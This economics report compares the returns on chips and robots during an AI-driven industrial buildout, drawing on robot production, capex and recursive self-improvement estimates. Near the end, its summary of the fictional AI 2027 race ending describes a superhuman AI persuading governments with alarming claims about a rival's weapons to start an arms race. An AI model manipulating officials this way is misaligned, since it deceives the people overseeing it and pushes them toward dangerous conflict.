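Davidson and Hadshar expect physical output to rise about tenfold in the first stage, and *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this could take a few years. AI might watch workers through phone cameras and advise them as they work, which Davidson and Hadshar estimate could double each worker's output. They also estimate that better-run organisations could triple output, and that office workers moving to manual jobs could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gives twelve, which they round to ten.

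The worker and firm estimates are based on existing differences in productivity. In studies of mostly manual jobs, the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average, and top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as typical ones. The tenfold total is probably too high, because good firms tend to hire good workers, so the two gains overlap, and because doubling the manual workforce would take as many recruits as there are manual workers now.

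Even a smaller gain would lower the early return on robots, because a robot is worth only what it would cost to have people do the same work. Suppose a warehouse worker costs $60,000 a year and a robot can replace one worker. If AI guidance lets people do twice as much for the same pay, the robot replaces only half a worker and saves $30,000 a year. If wages also doubled, the robot would still save $60,000, but former office workers competing for these jobs would make that less likely.

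The effect on the choice between chips and robots can be large. Take the earlier two-input model with an elasticity of 0.5, and suppose that people do nearly all the physical work at the start. Better guidance and more manual workers then quadruple the physical work people do. (This leaves out the gain from better-run organisations, which might help robots just as much.)

| Yearly return on one more dollar | Compute | Robots |
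|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| AI becomes ten times as efficient | 17 cents | 165 cents |
| People also do four times as much physical work | 163 cents | 102 cents |

Robots earn over a third less than they would with better AI alone. Compute earns almost ten times as much, because AI has far more physical work to direct. In this example, the first stage delays the switch point.

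### How quickly industry could produce robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, looks at individual parts and factories to estimate how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes that ordinary engineers and factory workers run the expansion. The table gives its estimates of yearly production at the end of 2030 if demand jumps at the end of 2027.

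| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable in 2030 | Plausible in 2030 if expansion goes well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no estimate | no estimate |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | no estimate | 150–600 million (from past demand shocks only) |
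| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The speed at which production doubles doesn't always indicate the return on investment. Output of humanoid robots has doubled every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing.

Past surges in demand suggest how fast production can grow. American output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War demand shock and 2.8 a year after it. In the most comparable cases, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Applying the same increase to humanoid robots gives production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière's own estimate is lower because it would take time to build new factories and obtain parts.

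A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, roughly 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The floor-space estimate relies partly on the assumption that the robot maker Agility will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 humanoids a year at a plant that now makes 150 to 500. This assumption is more believable because car factories produce about as many vehicles per square foot as it implies for humanoids.

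Of all the parts, precision reducers come closest to limiting production. These gears sit between a motor and a joint, reducing speed to increase force. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If no other industry bought any, current world output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that output could grow 10- to 30-fold under strong demand, since reducers are much easier to make than chips. But robots with highly dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers.

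### What each estimate can tell an investor

Binder's accounts give the average return on a complete set of machines once everything is automated. They don't reliably show which part will run short first, because each industry in the tables combines many products. Denain and Rivière's study is better for the first few years, but it leaves out robots that build robots and doesn't estimate what any robot would earn. Davidson and Hadshar cover both the early years and full automation, with much rougher numbers.

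Binder checks his robot numbers against Epoch AI's and calls them broadly comparable. His model reaches 20 million robots after about four years at emergency hours, while Epoch AI's Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 15 million humanoids a year possible after three years of strong demand. But their estimate is global and his covers only the United States, so his buildout is considerably faster than the comparison suggests.

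None of the estimates shows that robots can do the work. Denain and Rivière write that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work. Binder argues that good control is what has been missing, since machines operated remotely by people have long handled radioactive material and even performed surgery. This is decent evidence that capable robots are possible, but it doesn't show when they will arrive or what they will cost. The person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

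An investor has to allow for the chance that robots won't prove capable. Suppose they return 80% a year if they do, and otherwise sit idle and lose 20% a year to wear and falling prices. Buying them now has a higher expected return than a safe 10% a year only if the chance that they prove capable is above 30%.

### Materials, specialised parts and falling returns

Fast growth would require mining poorer ores. Binder estimates that copper mining would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne if the economy doubled in size, and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. He calculates that realistic increases in capital requirements for all metals would lower the growth rate by only about two percentage points, because mining is a small part of the economy. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical uses.

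Oil is a harder limit. By Binder's figures, building enough capital for an economy four times as large would nearly exhaust oil reserves. He proposes switching to other energy sources, at the lower returns given above.

Davidson and Hadshar respond to worries about resource limits by arguing that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes and better ways to mine. But those economies took decades to double. If output doubled every year, people would have to find each substitute within months.

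The need for specialised inputs is a stronger objection. A reader of Binder's first post suggested that production of the most advanced chips might be too hard to double every year, but doubted that this would prevent fairly fast growth. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital required, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. He added that he hadn't investigated this in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of his broader industry categories.

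An input can limit robot production even if it makes up a small share of the cost. A robot without its reducer gears, for example, is useless however little they cost. If advanced chips were the slowest input to double, compute would be the scarcer form of capital, and money should move back towards chip plants even during a robot boom.

Returns could also fall if some tasks prove hard to automate and become the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe. Binder answers that people freed from other work could do those tasks. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow about 20-fold before labour ran short, which would take a little over four years at one doubling a year. He expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then. But his argument assumes that workers can move freely between tasks, as Korinek and Suh's model does. As labour became scarce, wages for the remaining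 tasks would rise and reduce the return on machines well before production had grown 20-fold.

Another reader asked who would buy so much output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, so demand could last for at least three doublings. He also expects countries and companies to keep reinvesting to stay ahead of rivals. But he measures growth in physical output and does not convert it into money. If machines became plentiful much faster than the things people want to buy with their profits, such as land or human services, owners could double their machines every year and still earn a return of much less than 100% a year.

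## What firms now spend on data centres and on robots

Binder's automated economy would need about $2.30 of robots for every dollar of compute. Firms today spend far more on compute than on robots. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of cloud companies' accounts, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect their capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment that last for years) to reach $720–740 billion in 2026. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon and Google expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending is likely to reach a trillion dollars. The 2026 total is about 3% of the $25 trillion a year that the planner in *GATE* would put into AI.

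Press reports often give $207 billion for the same quarter, a Financial Times figure cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Amazon accounts for nearly all of the difference from Fitzgerald's figure, because Fitzgerald includes equipment that Amazon acquired through finance leases. The gap is wider over nine months. The Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* totals purchases of $496.7 billion, while Fitzgerald gives more than $515 billion, probably because it again includes the leased equipment.

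Part of what newspapers call AI spending is physical automation. The Financial Times wrote that most of the $207 billion went on chips and server sites, but Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) repeated the figure and called all of it "AI-related". Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, or 65%. The rest includes warehouses, some of them full of robots.

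Firms other than these four also buy chips. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres.

### Sales of robots

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The IFR is the industry's trade body and collects sales data from nearly all suppliers. The number of robots in use grew by 9% to 5 million. The IFR expects factories to install 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7% a year after 2026.

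Spending on robots is small. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values yearly installations at a record $16.7 billion, an estimate that IFR extrapolates from prices in five countries. IFR released the figure in January 2026, when its latest annual data covered 2024, so it probably refers to the 542,000 robots installed that year, at an average of about $31,000 each. At the same average price, the robots installed in 2025 would have cost about $18.5 billion, roughly the difference between the two counts of technology firms' spending over nine months.

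China installed 354,000 of the robots, or 59%. The United States came second with almost 38,500. At the average price, those were worth about $1.2 billion, which the four technology firms spend in roughly half a day. The four firms are all American, and the totals above leave out Chinese spending on compute. Investment in China may be split much more evenly between compute and robots.

Chinese policy favours robots. In *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026), IFR credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago, and China's plan for 2026–2030 directs AI research towards physical uses. IFR doesn't put an amount on this support, so it can't be included in a comparison of totals, but subsidies would lower what a robot has to earn for its buyer. In the earlier example, each dollar of robots had to earn 30 cents a year. If a government paid a fifth of the price,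 that would fall to 24 cents.

Robots outside factories are harder to count. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 service robots for professional use in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes from year to year, and IFR doesn't scale them up to the whole industry.

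In the same release, IFR counts about 7,000 humanoid robots, less than half of Denain and Rivière's 16,000 for the same year. IFR includes only robots taller than 140 cm that are meant for commercial and professional use beyond research and entertainment. Even so, IFR's secretary general Susanne Bieller told Reuters that many of these humanoids weren't doing productive work. In The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, she says the buyers were research institutions or companies that use the robots to generate training data. Carmakers were testing them in single- or double-digit numbers per plant.

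### Money for companies that make robots

Venture capital for robotics has grown faster than robot sales. Investment reached $33.4 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $28.7 billion in all of 2025 and less than $5 billion in 2020, according to PitchBook data reported by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*AI狂潮下一个风口来了*, 2026). Chip.pl, citing CNBC, gives a lower figure of $26 billion for 2025. Humanoid robots alone have drawn nearly $12 billion in 2026, more than double the record set in 2025, according to Dealroom data cited by Lichtenberg (*Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, 2026).

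These sums are investments in start-ups rather than spending on robots. The start-ups use the money for salaries, prototypes and computing, and may keep some of it in the bank for years. Two of the largest deals that 金融界 lists went to Skild AI ($1.4 billion) and Physical Intelligence (about $1 billion), which develop AI models that control robots. Training those models takes chips, so part of the money for robotics adds to demand for compute. The list also includes $5 billion for the weapons maker Anduril and $1.75 billion for Saronic, which builds autonomous ships. If PitchBook counts both of these deals, they make up a fifth of its total for the half-year.

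Tesla's accounts show a similar mixture. In October 2026 the company lowered its planned capital expenditure for the year from over $25 billion to "over $20B", the wording in its quarterly filing (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*). That is still more than twice the $8.53 billion it spent in 2025 (Asianet Newsable, *TSLA Stock Trades Flat After Hours Following Drop In Q3 Revenue*).

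Tesla's spending cut is weak evidence of a retreat from robots, though several reports treated it as one. The Straits Times' *Tesla cuts spending before potential SpaceX deal* (2026) attributes the cut to low spending on AI and robotics but adds that Tesla didn't say what it would spend less on. The budget also covers cars, batteries, data centres and a chip plant, and Tesla doesn't publish the share for Optimus, its humanoid robot. Elon Musk's comments to analysts are better evidence of trouble. He expects problems with the supply chain, training data and hand design to last until about the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *Tesla cuts capex plan to $20 billion, raising doubts over AI ambitions* (2026).

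### Which totals are comparable

| Measure | Amount | Period | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of four technology firms | $720–740 billion | 2026, forecast | Mostly chips and data centres, but also warehouses and other assets |
| Industrial robot installations | $16.7 billion | Probably 2024 | New industrial robots |
| Tesla's capital expenditure | About $20 billion | 2026, forecast | Car and robot production, batteries, compute, a chip plant |
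| Venture capital for robotics and physical AI | $33.4 billion | First half of 2026 | Shares in companies |
| Venture capital for humanoids | Nearly $12 billion | January to November 2026 | Shares in companies |

Only the first two rows are close to comparable, since both measure purchases of new equipment. Adding venture capital to robot sales would mix funding with purchases and count some money twice, because a start-up may use its investors' money to buy robots.

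Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four firms spent about $250 billion in 2024, 15 times the value of that year's industrial robots. If robot prices don't change, the 655,000 robots that IFR forecasts for 2026 would be worth about $20 billion, and the ratio would rise to 36.

That ratio probably overstates the difference. A factory also pays for grippers, safety fences and the engineers who set the robot up. If these cost twice as much as the robot, and only three-quarters of the technology firms' spending is for compute, the ratio for 2026 drops to 9. Including service robots would lower it further, while including other buyers of chips would raise it. Firms are still putting many times as much new money into compute as into robots.

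### What a data centre has to earn

As noted earlier in this report, a dollar of compute has to earn 50 cents in its first year because chips lose value quickly, but chips are only part of a data centre. Fitzgerald reports that in the third quarter, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres. Google expects the servers to last six years and the data centres seven to 40 years.

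Suppose the building wears out at 3% a year and holds its price. If the money could earn 10% elsewhere, the building has to earn 13 cents a year per dollar. A dollar split as Google splits it then has to earn about 37 cents, much closer to the 30 cents for robots.

Businesses usually express returns on equipment as a payback period, the time a machine takes to earn back its price. At these hurdles, a data centre must earn back its price within 2.7 years at its first-year earnings, and a robot within 3.3 years. A three-year payback would therefore meet the hurdle for a robot but not for a data centre. Comparing payback periods directly favours whichever machine loses value faster.

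Rents are the most direct evidence of what another chip earns, because they show what customers will pay for it now. Suppose a chip and its share of a data centre cost $40,000, and the owner rents it out 80% of the time at $2.50 an hour. That brings in $17,500 a year. After $3,500 for electricity and staff, the annual return is 35 cents per dollar invested, just below the hurdle of 37 cents. At $2.75 an hour, the return would be 39 cents and the chip would be worth buying. A change in rents like the one SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 can therefore reverse the decision.

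Company accounts give a rougher idea. Google's cloud revenue rose by 103% in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter, Business Standard reports, an increase of about $62 billion a year. Google's capital expenditure was $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That is 47 cents of new annual sales per dollar invested. It isn't a return, because Google has to pay for electricity and staff out of those sales, and some of the growth came from equipment it bought in 2025. But much of the $132 billion went into chips for search and for Google's own AI models, which add nothing to cloud revenue. The true return could be well above or below the hurdle.

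The four firms lost about $900 billion of market value after reporting these results. Alphabet, Google's parent, fell the most, but its search revenue had also slowed, so its fall may reflect more than investors' view of data centres.

### What a robot has to earn

Factories keep buying more industrial robots, which is the best evidence that these robots pay off. Buyers have decades of experience with welding and handling robots and can predict fairly well how much another one will save. Their purchases provide little evidence about robots for other work, where savings depend on how often a person has to step in.

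A robot that costs $30,000 to buy and $60,000 to install has to earn $27,000 a year if each dollar invested must return 30 cents a year. If it replaces a worker who costs $60,000 a year and needs $10,000 of maintenance itself, the robot earns $50,000 a year and pays for itself in under two years. If somebody has to help it half the time, it earns only $20,000 and isn't worth buying. These numbers are illustrative, but the second case resembles most humanoids today, since the IFR says they often need a person to operate them remotely.

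An investor at the venture firm Vertex Ventures argues in The Business Times' *Beyond the backflipping humanoid* that buyers want the lowest cost per task, so machines built for one job will beat humanoids. A floor-cleaning robot, for example, doesn't need shoulders or hands. The reasoning is sound, although Vertex invests in such machines and the article gives no measured paybacks. Its closest evidence is that Waymo's driverless taxis sell about half a million rides a week, which shows there is demand but doesn't show that the cars earn back their cost.

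Some sellers of robot software have paying customers. 金融界 reports that Skild AI has annual recurring revenue of $100 million from more than 60 customers, and that revenue and signed contracts at its competitor Field AI exceed $100 million. Both figures come from the sellers, and neither measures output per robot. Rental prices for robots could eventually provide better evidence, as they do for chips. IFR says renting is already the main business model for transport and logistics robots in the United States, but its release doesn't include prices.

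### Why higher spending doesn't mean higher returns

If firms followed the equal-returns rule, the last dollar spent on chips and the last dollar spent on robots would each earn just its required return, however much firms spent on each in total. A bakery spends more on flour than on yeast, but that doesn't make another bag of flour the better purchase. So a firm that learns its competitors spend 36 times as much on compute as on robots still has to work out what it would gain from one more robot.

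Marginal returns also depend on how much capital is already in place, which one year's spending doesn't measure. Replacing all 5 million industrial robots at the average price would cost about $154 billion. Fitzgerald puts the four technology firms' capital spending over their whole history at more than $2 trillion, though some of that went on assets that have long since worn out. In the two-input model, more compute relative to robots raises the return on robots, so the imbalance, taken alone, would favour buying robots.

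That argument applies only to robots that can do the work required. In the model, robots do whatever physical work the economy needs, but most real robots do a few tasks in carefully arranged surroundings. People still do the rest, so the physical work that complements today's chips is mainly human labour. Spending on robots may be low simply because suitable machines aren't for sale yet.

Investors may also be paying for later profits. Figure AI, which makes humanoids, was valued at $39 billion in 2025. Its 2026 revenue is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars, according to estimates cited in the Business Times article, so the valuation is more than a thousand times a year's sales. If Figure will be worth either $500 billion in ten years or nothing, then $39 billion is a fair price at a 10% discount rate and a 20% chance of success. An investor could accept those odds and still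 expect most of today's robots to lose money.

Data centres involve similar bets. Meta expects to make its AI model Muse, which is very expensive to run, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That would let it turn a profit once revenue grows. If Meta is right, and other firms' AI improves as much, each chip will soon do far more work. Whether that makes further chips more or less attractive than robots depends on the elasticity of substitution, as in the earlier example of a tenfold improvement.

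### The shortage of robot data

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but robots have no comparable store of recorded movements. Oana Jinga, a co-founder of the British warehouse-robot maker Dexory, told Lichtenberg in November 2026 that the industry lacks the data to train physical AI properly. She described humanoid companies building "robot gyms" and giving people goggles and gloves to record how they move. Dexory benefits from this view because it sells data that its robots collect, but Musk had named the same problem a month earlier, even though it was embarrassing for Tesla.

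Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the shortage of robot training data a "100,000-year data gap", after the time a person would need to read all the text used to train large language models. Paid workers in warehouses in China and the United States generate robot data, but eight hours of work produce only eight hours of data.

Closing the gap may cost less than its size suggests. A hundred thousand years is about 880 million hours, and recording that much work at $15 an hour would cost about $13 billion. That is close to what venture investors put into humanoid companies in the first eleven months of 2026, and under 2% of the four technology firms' yearly capital spending. If every hour had to be recorded on a robot, and each robot ran for 8,000 hours a year, about 110,000 robots could record it all in one year.

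This calculation assumes that an hour of folding laundry is equal to an hour of reading, which nobody has shown. Text also covers a huge range of subjects, while a million hours in one warehouse would teach a robot mostly about that warehouse. Andrei Danescu, Dexory's chief executive and co-founder, argues that companies need to record the same operation every day to learn how it changes, which would take years whatever the budget.

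Forecasts for robotics differ widely. Brad Porter, who once ran Amazon's robotics business and now heads the robot maker Cobot, expects major progress in dexterity within 9 to 18 months. The founder of Unitree, a leading Chinese maker of humanoids, thinks robotics could be up to ten years from its equivalent of ChatGPT. Both have robots to sell, which makes the Unitree founder's caution more persuasive.

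The shortage lowers what a robot earns now, because an unreliable machine needs supervision. But it also gives companies a reason to buy some robots early, because the data they collect could make later ones useful. Many of the 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 seem to have been bought for this reason. If recordings of people or simulated practice prove good enough, early robots will lose that extra value, and waiting will make more sense.

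### Competition for builders and power

Google spent as much as $18 billion on data centres in the third quarter, about what the world spends on industrial robots in a year. Data centres and robot factories both need construction crews, electricians, transformers and grid connections.

There are signs that construction is limiting data centres. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Google has signed $924 billion of future purchase commitments and has a further $152 billion in other obligations and leases that haven't started. The agreements cover technical infrastructure, inventory and energy. Firms that book supplies years ahead leave less for later buyers, and most makers of humanoid robots are not yet ready to order large factories.

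These figures don't measure how much a new data centre lengthens a nearby factory's wait for a transformer or raises what it pays an electrician. Total spending can't show this, because suppliers may expand enough to serve both.

When power is scarce, returns per dollar are not enough to decide who should get it. Suppose a 100-megawatt grid connection could serve either a $4 billion data centre or a $1 billion robot factory. The data centre would earn 5 cents per dollar above its required return, or $200 million a year. The factory would earn 10 cents, or $100 million. The data centre's owner could outbid the factory's for the connection, even though each dollar in the factory earns a larger surplus. If both could get power, the factory would be the better use of the next dollar.

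## Whether investing in chips first delays or speeds the industrial buildout

Giving a scarce grid connection to a data centre instead of a robot factory delays the factory, but may still speed up the industrial buildout. AI running on the new chips might find better robot designs, and factories built later might then multiply faster. Building robots first could also work, because robots that build chip plants and power stations would eventually increase the supply of compute. The better order depends on how much and how soon each kind of capital speeds up the other.

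### When a late start pays off

Suppose a country can build robot factories now, using a design that doubles their number every two years. If it waits two years, it can start with the same money and a better design that doubles their number every year. In year 2, the early starter has two factories and the late starter has one. In year 4 both have four, and from then on the late starter is ahead. If the better design only cuts the doubling time to 1.5 years, the late starter doesn't catch up until year 8, when both have 16.

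More generally, a country that waits w years to shorten the doubling time from D to d years catches up in year

w × D / (D − d)

Small improvements are therefore rarely worth waiting for. If a two-year wait cuts the doubling time from 2 years to 1.8, the delayed buildout only catches up in year 20 with one that started immediately.

This comparison assumes that the early starter's factories keep copying the old design forever. The table shows the number of factories in year 6 under other assumptions and ignores wear.

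| Strategy | New design doubles in 1 year | New design doubles in 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Wait two years | 16 | 6.3 |
| Start now; old factories only copy themselves | 8 | 8 |
| Start now; old factories stay slow but build the new design from year 2 | 17 | 10 |
| Start now; upgrade old factories for free in year 2 | 32 | 13 |

If slow factories can build fast ones, starting late has no advantage in either column. In the first column, the early starter's 17 factories, two of which are slow, produce exactly as much as the late starter's 16. If the early starter can upgrade its factories, it permanently remains twice as far along as the late starter.

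In this example, the early starter stays ahead as long as more than half the value of its first factories carries over to the new design. Buildings, power lines and general machine tools would probably still be useful, but moulds for one particular robot hand would not.

Waiting to build factories can also be worthwhile if the money earns enough elsewhere in the meantime. The first factories double their owner's money in two years, a return of 41% a year. In the earlier example, chips lost about 40% of their value each year to wear and falling prices, so they would have to earn about 80 cents a year per dollar invested to match that return.

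The case for buying chips first also requires that the chips make the better design arrive sooner. Suppose the early starter can upgrade its factories but gets the new design later because it bought fewer chips. It still ends up ahead unless the design arrives after the catch-up date. Buying chips first must therefore bring forward a design with a one-year doubling time by more than two years, or one with a 1.5-year doubling time by more than six.

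The experience of building factories may itself lead to the better design, and a country that waits doesn't gain that experience. At the learning rates Davidson and Hadshar expect, a country that starts with a two-year doubling time would halve it after two to ten years.

### How much sooner more chips would bring better designs

AI companies use chips to train models, run experiments, and run AI systems that help with research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how chips and human researchers together improve AI algorithms. If a company divides its research budget well, 1% more of any input raises its research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget, so 1% more of an input with a 40% share adds 0.4%.

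Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If chips account for the other two-thirds, doubling the chips used for research raises research effort by about 59%. But they assume that research effort already triples each year, so an extra 59% puts a company only about five months ahead of schedule.

Getting two years ahead would take about 27 times as many research chips. The budget-share rule is least reliable for changes this large, and the real number could be higher if chips are a poor substitute for researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to measure this substitution.

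By the same arithmetic, today's robot spending seems to slow AI research only slightly. Spending on industrial robots is about 3% of the four largest cloud companies' capital spending. If all of it went to chips every year instead, AI research would be about a week ahead. Moving the same amount from chips to robots would double robot spending, although few robots for sale can yet do new kinds of work.

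Extra chips could bring a larger gain if better AI speeds up the search for still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more human researchers or more training compute.

Feedback has to overcome the growing difficulty of research. By one estimate, research effort has to double each time algorithms become twice as efficient to keep progress steady. That doubling in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, by about 4.5 points. Progress would therefore sustain itself if each 4.5-point gain doubled research effort, or increased it by about 15% per point.

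Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in an AI model's score has recently made engineers about 9% more productive. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises research effort by only about half, so each further doubling takes longer unless companies add chips or researchers.

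Even 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and engineers' work is only part of research. If people's work accounts for a third of research effort, making people four times as productive adds only about 3% per point. But the most recent points may add much more than the average. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

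Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a research note from METR (2026), which tests advanced AI systems, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Observing faster progress wouldn't settle the question. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), research can speed up without amplifying itself, and it can start amplifying itself before anyone notices an acceleration. Rising difficulty can later end the amplification.

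80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that once AI does the research, making algorithms twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress sustains itself if doubling the research effort at least doubles the algorithms' efficiency. According to the article, there is a good chance of this, while Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is right at the threshold.

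The value of extra chips depends partly on how much AI progress speeds up further AI progress. If this feedback is weak, progress slows unless companies keep buying hardware, so getting better robot designs soon requires continued spending on chips. If it is strong, the chips already installed could produce better designs, and the shortage of robots and factories would become more urgent.

Better AI algorithms might still do little for robots. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter for the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, mainly in fields such as software and mathematics, where computers can check results quickly. Engineers, however, have to test a robot's grip on real objects, and robot makers are short of training data.

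More chips alone can't remove those limits. Davidson and Hadshar note that some technologies may not advance faster until the industrial buildout has begun, because researchers need physical equipment for their experiments. Building robots early could therefore make later chips more useful for research.

### How robots could increase the supply of chips

Davidson and Hadshar expect a rapid industrial buildout to feed back into AI progress by increasing the world's supply of energy and compute.

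Suppose a country has $100 billion to spend. It can buy chips, or it can buy robots that add $40 billion worth of compute capital a year, net of material costs. Chips and robots both wear out at 10% a year, and prices don't change.

| End of year | Compute left if the country buys chips | Compute built if the country buys robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 billion | $40 billion |
| 2 | $81 billion | $72 billion |
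| 3 | $73 billion | $97 billion |
| 4 | $66 billion | $117 billion |

Buying robots first gives the country less compute than buying chips first for two years but more from the third year on, and the country still has most of its robots. If new compute takes two years to come into service because chip plants are slow to build, buying robots first leads to more compute from the fourth year. If there is no delay but chip plants can add only $20 billion of compute a year, it leads to more from the fifth year.

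Chips and robots compete for the first $100 billion, but later, having more of one can raise the return on the other. Robots make compute more plentiful, and if thinking and physical work are hard to substitute for each other, plentiful compute makes additional robots more valuable. Chips bought now can also raise the later return on robots by improving the software that controls them.

Investing in robots first would increase the supply of chips only if a shortage of physical labour were limiting it. Robots could pour concrete and install cooling equipment, but they wouldn't overcome local opposition to a project. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If permits or a few specialised machines hold back new capacity, money spent on construction robots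 adds little compute.

Cunningham and colleagues also model feedback through the whole economy, in which better AI raises output and higher output pays for more compute. With the values above, including 9% more research effort per point on the index, the combined feedback would, by their condition, sustain itself if each point raised economic output by about 4%. That calculation leaves out any gain from extra data.

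Current expectations are far below 4%. In one survey, more than 5,000 executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over three years. But the survey mostly reflects AI used in existing businesses. Robots that build chip plants could increase the supply of compute much faster than they increase total output, because they would work directly on the scarce input.

Better chip designs strengthen the case for building plants early, because a design adds no computing power until a plant produces it. *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* discusses a period in which computing power per dollar rose a millionfold while research effort rose 18-fold. That is about 20 doublings in performance for about four doublings in effort. If AI did the research, each doubling in performance would roughly double the AI workforce once the new chips were made, which is much more than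 the next doubling would need.

An investor can fund some parts of the industrial buildout early and delay others. Power stations and transformer factories take years to build, and they can serve data centres now and robot factories later, so they keep their value if robot designs change. Tools made for one type of robot lose their value when a better type arrives, so it makes more sense to delay those.

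### The order in published scenarios

Several detailed scenarios describe when AI would lead to a robot buildout. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss three phases much like those in Davidson and Hadshar's earlier note. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a fictional account of the next few years. Their follow-up, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), describes what they think governments should do and isn't meant as a forecast.

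| Scenario | What leads to the robot buildout | When | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | AI-directed workers reach their limits while demand for physical work continues | After AI research has accelerated; no year given | An argument about which tasks are easier to automate |
| Davidson and MacAskill, for Forethought | Self-reproducing machines follow AI-directed human labour | No year in the published summary | An order of phases |
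| *AI 2027*, race ending | An arms race between the United States and China | Mid-2028 | An assumption of the story |
| *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project | Growth continues under limits that governments negotiate | The 2030s | A policy proposal, with growth figures from an economic model |

Davidson and Hadshar give several reasons to expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work. One is the shortage of data on physical work. Another is that companies can run millions of copies of a new AI model at once, but would need years to build millions of robots.

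These reasons concern which machines will work first, and don't settle which ones investors should fund first. Robots are slow to produce, which is a reason to start building factories before the software is ready. Davidson and Hadshar's evidence on the speed of progress is also weaker than their reasons for expecting the machines to work in that order. They think robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with about two years for AI chips, so robots could be improving faster than chips. They cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40% a year, whereas Kording and Marinescu's figures for industrial robots imply about 5%.

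*AI 2027* describes a rapid switch to building factories. In its race ending, an AI system far more capable than any person persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AI systems make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones with few regulations, and investors put in trillions of dollars. People build the factories under AI direction, using designs that are "generations ahead". Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month.

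A late start looks best in that situation, because the AI finds a much better design before anyone builds the factories. The zones also buy parts and equipment from the existing economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a robot economy would take about a year to double if it were fully independent, and less with this trade. That agrees with Binder's estimate, but it covers only the speed of the buildout once it has started and doesn't show whether 2028 is the right time to start.

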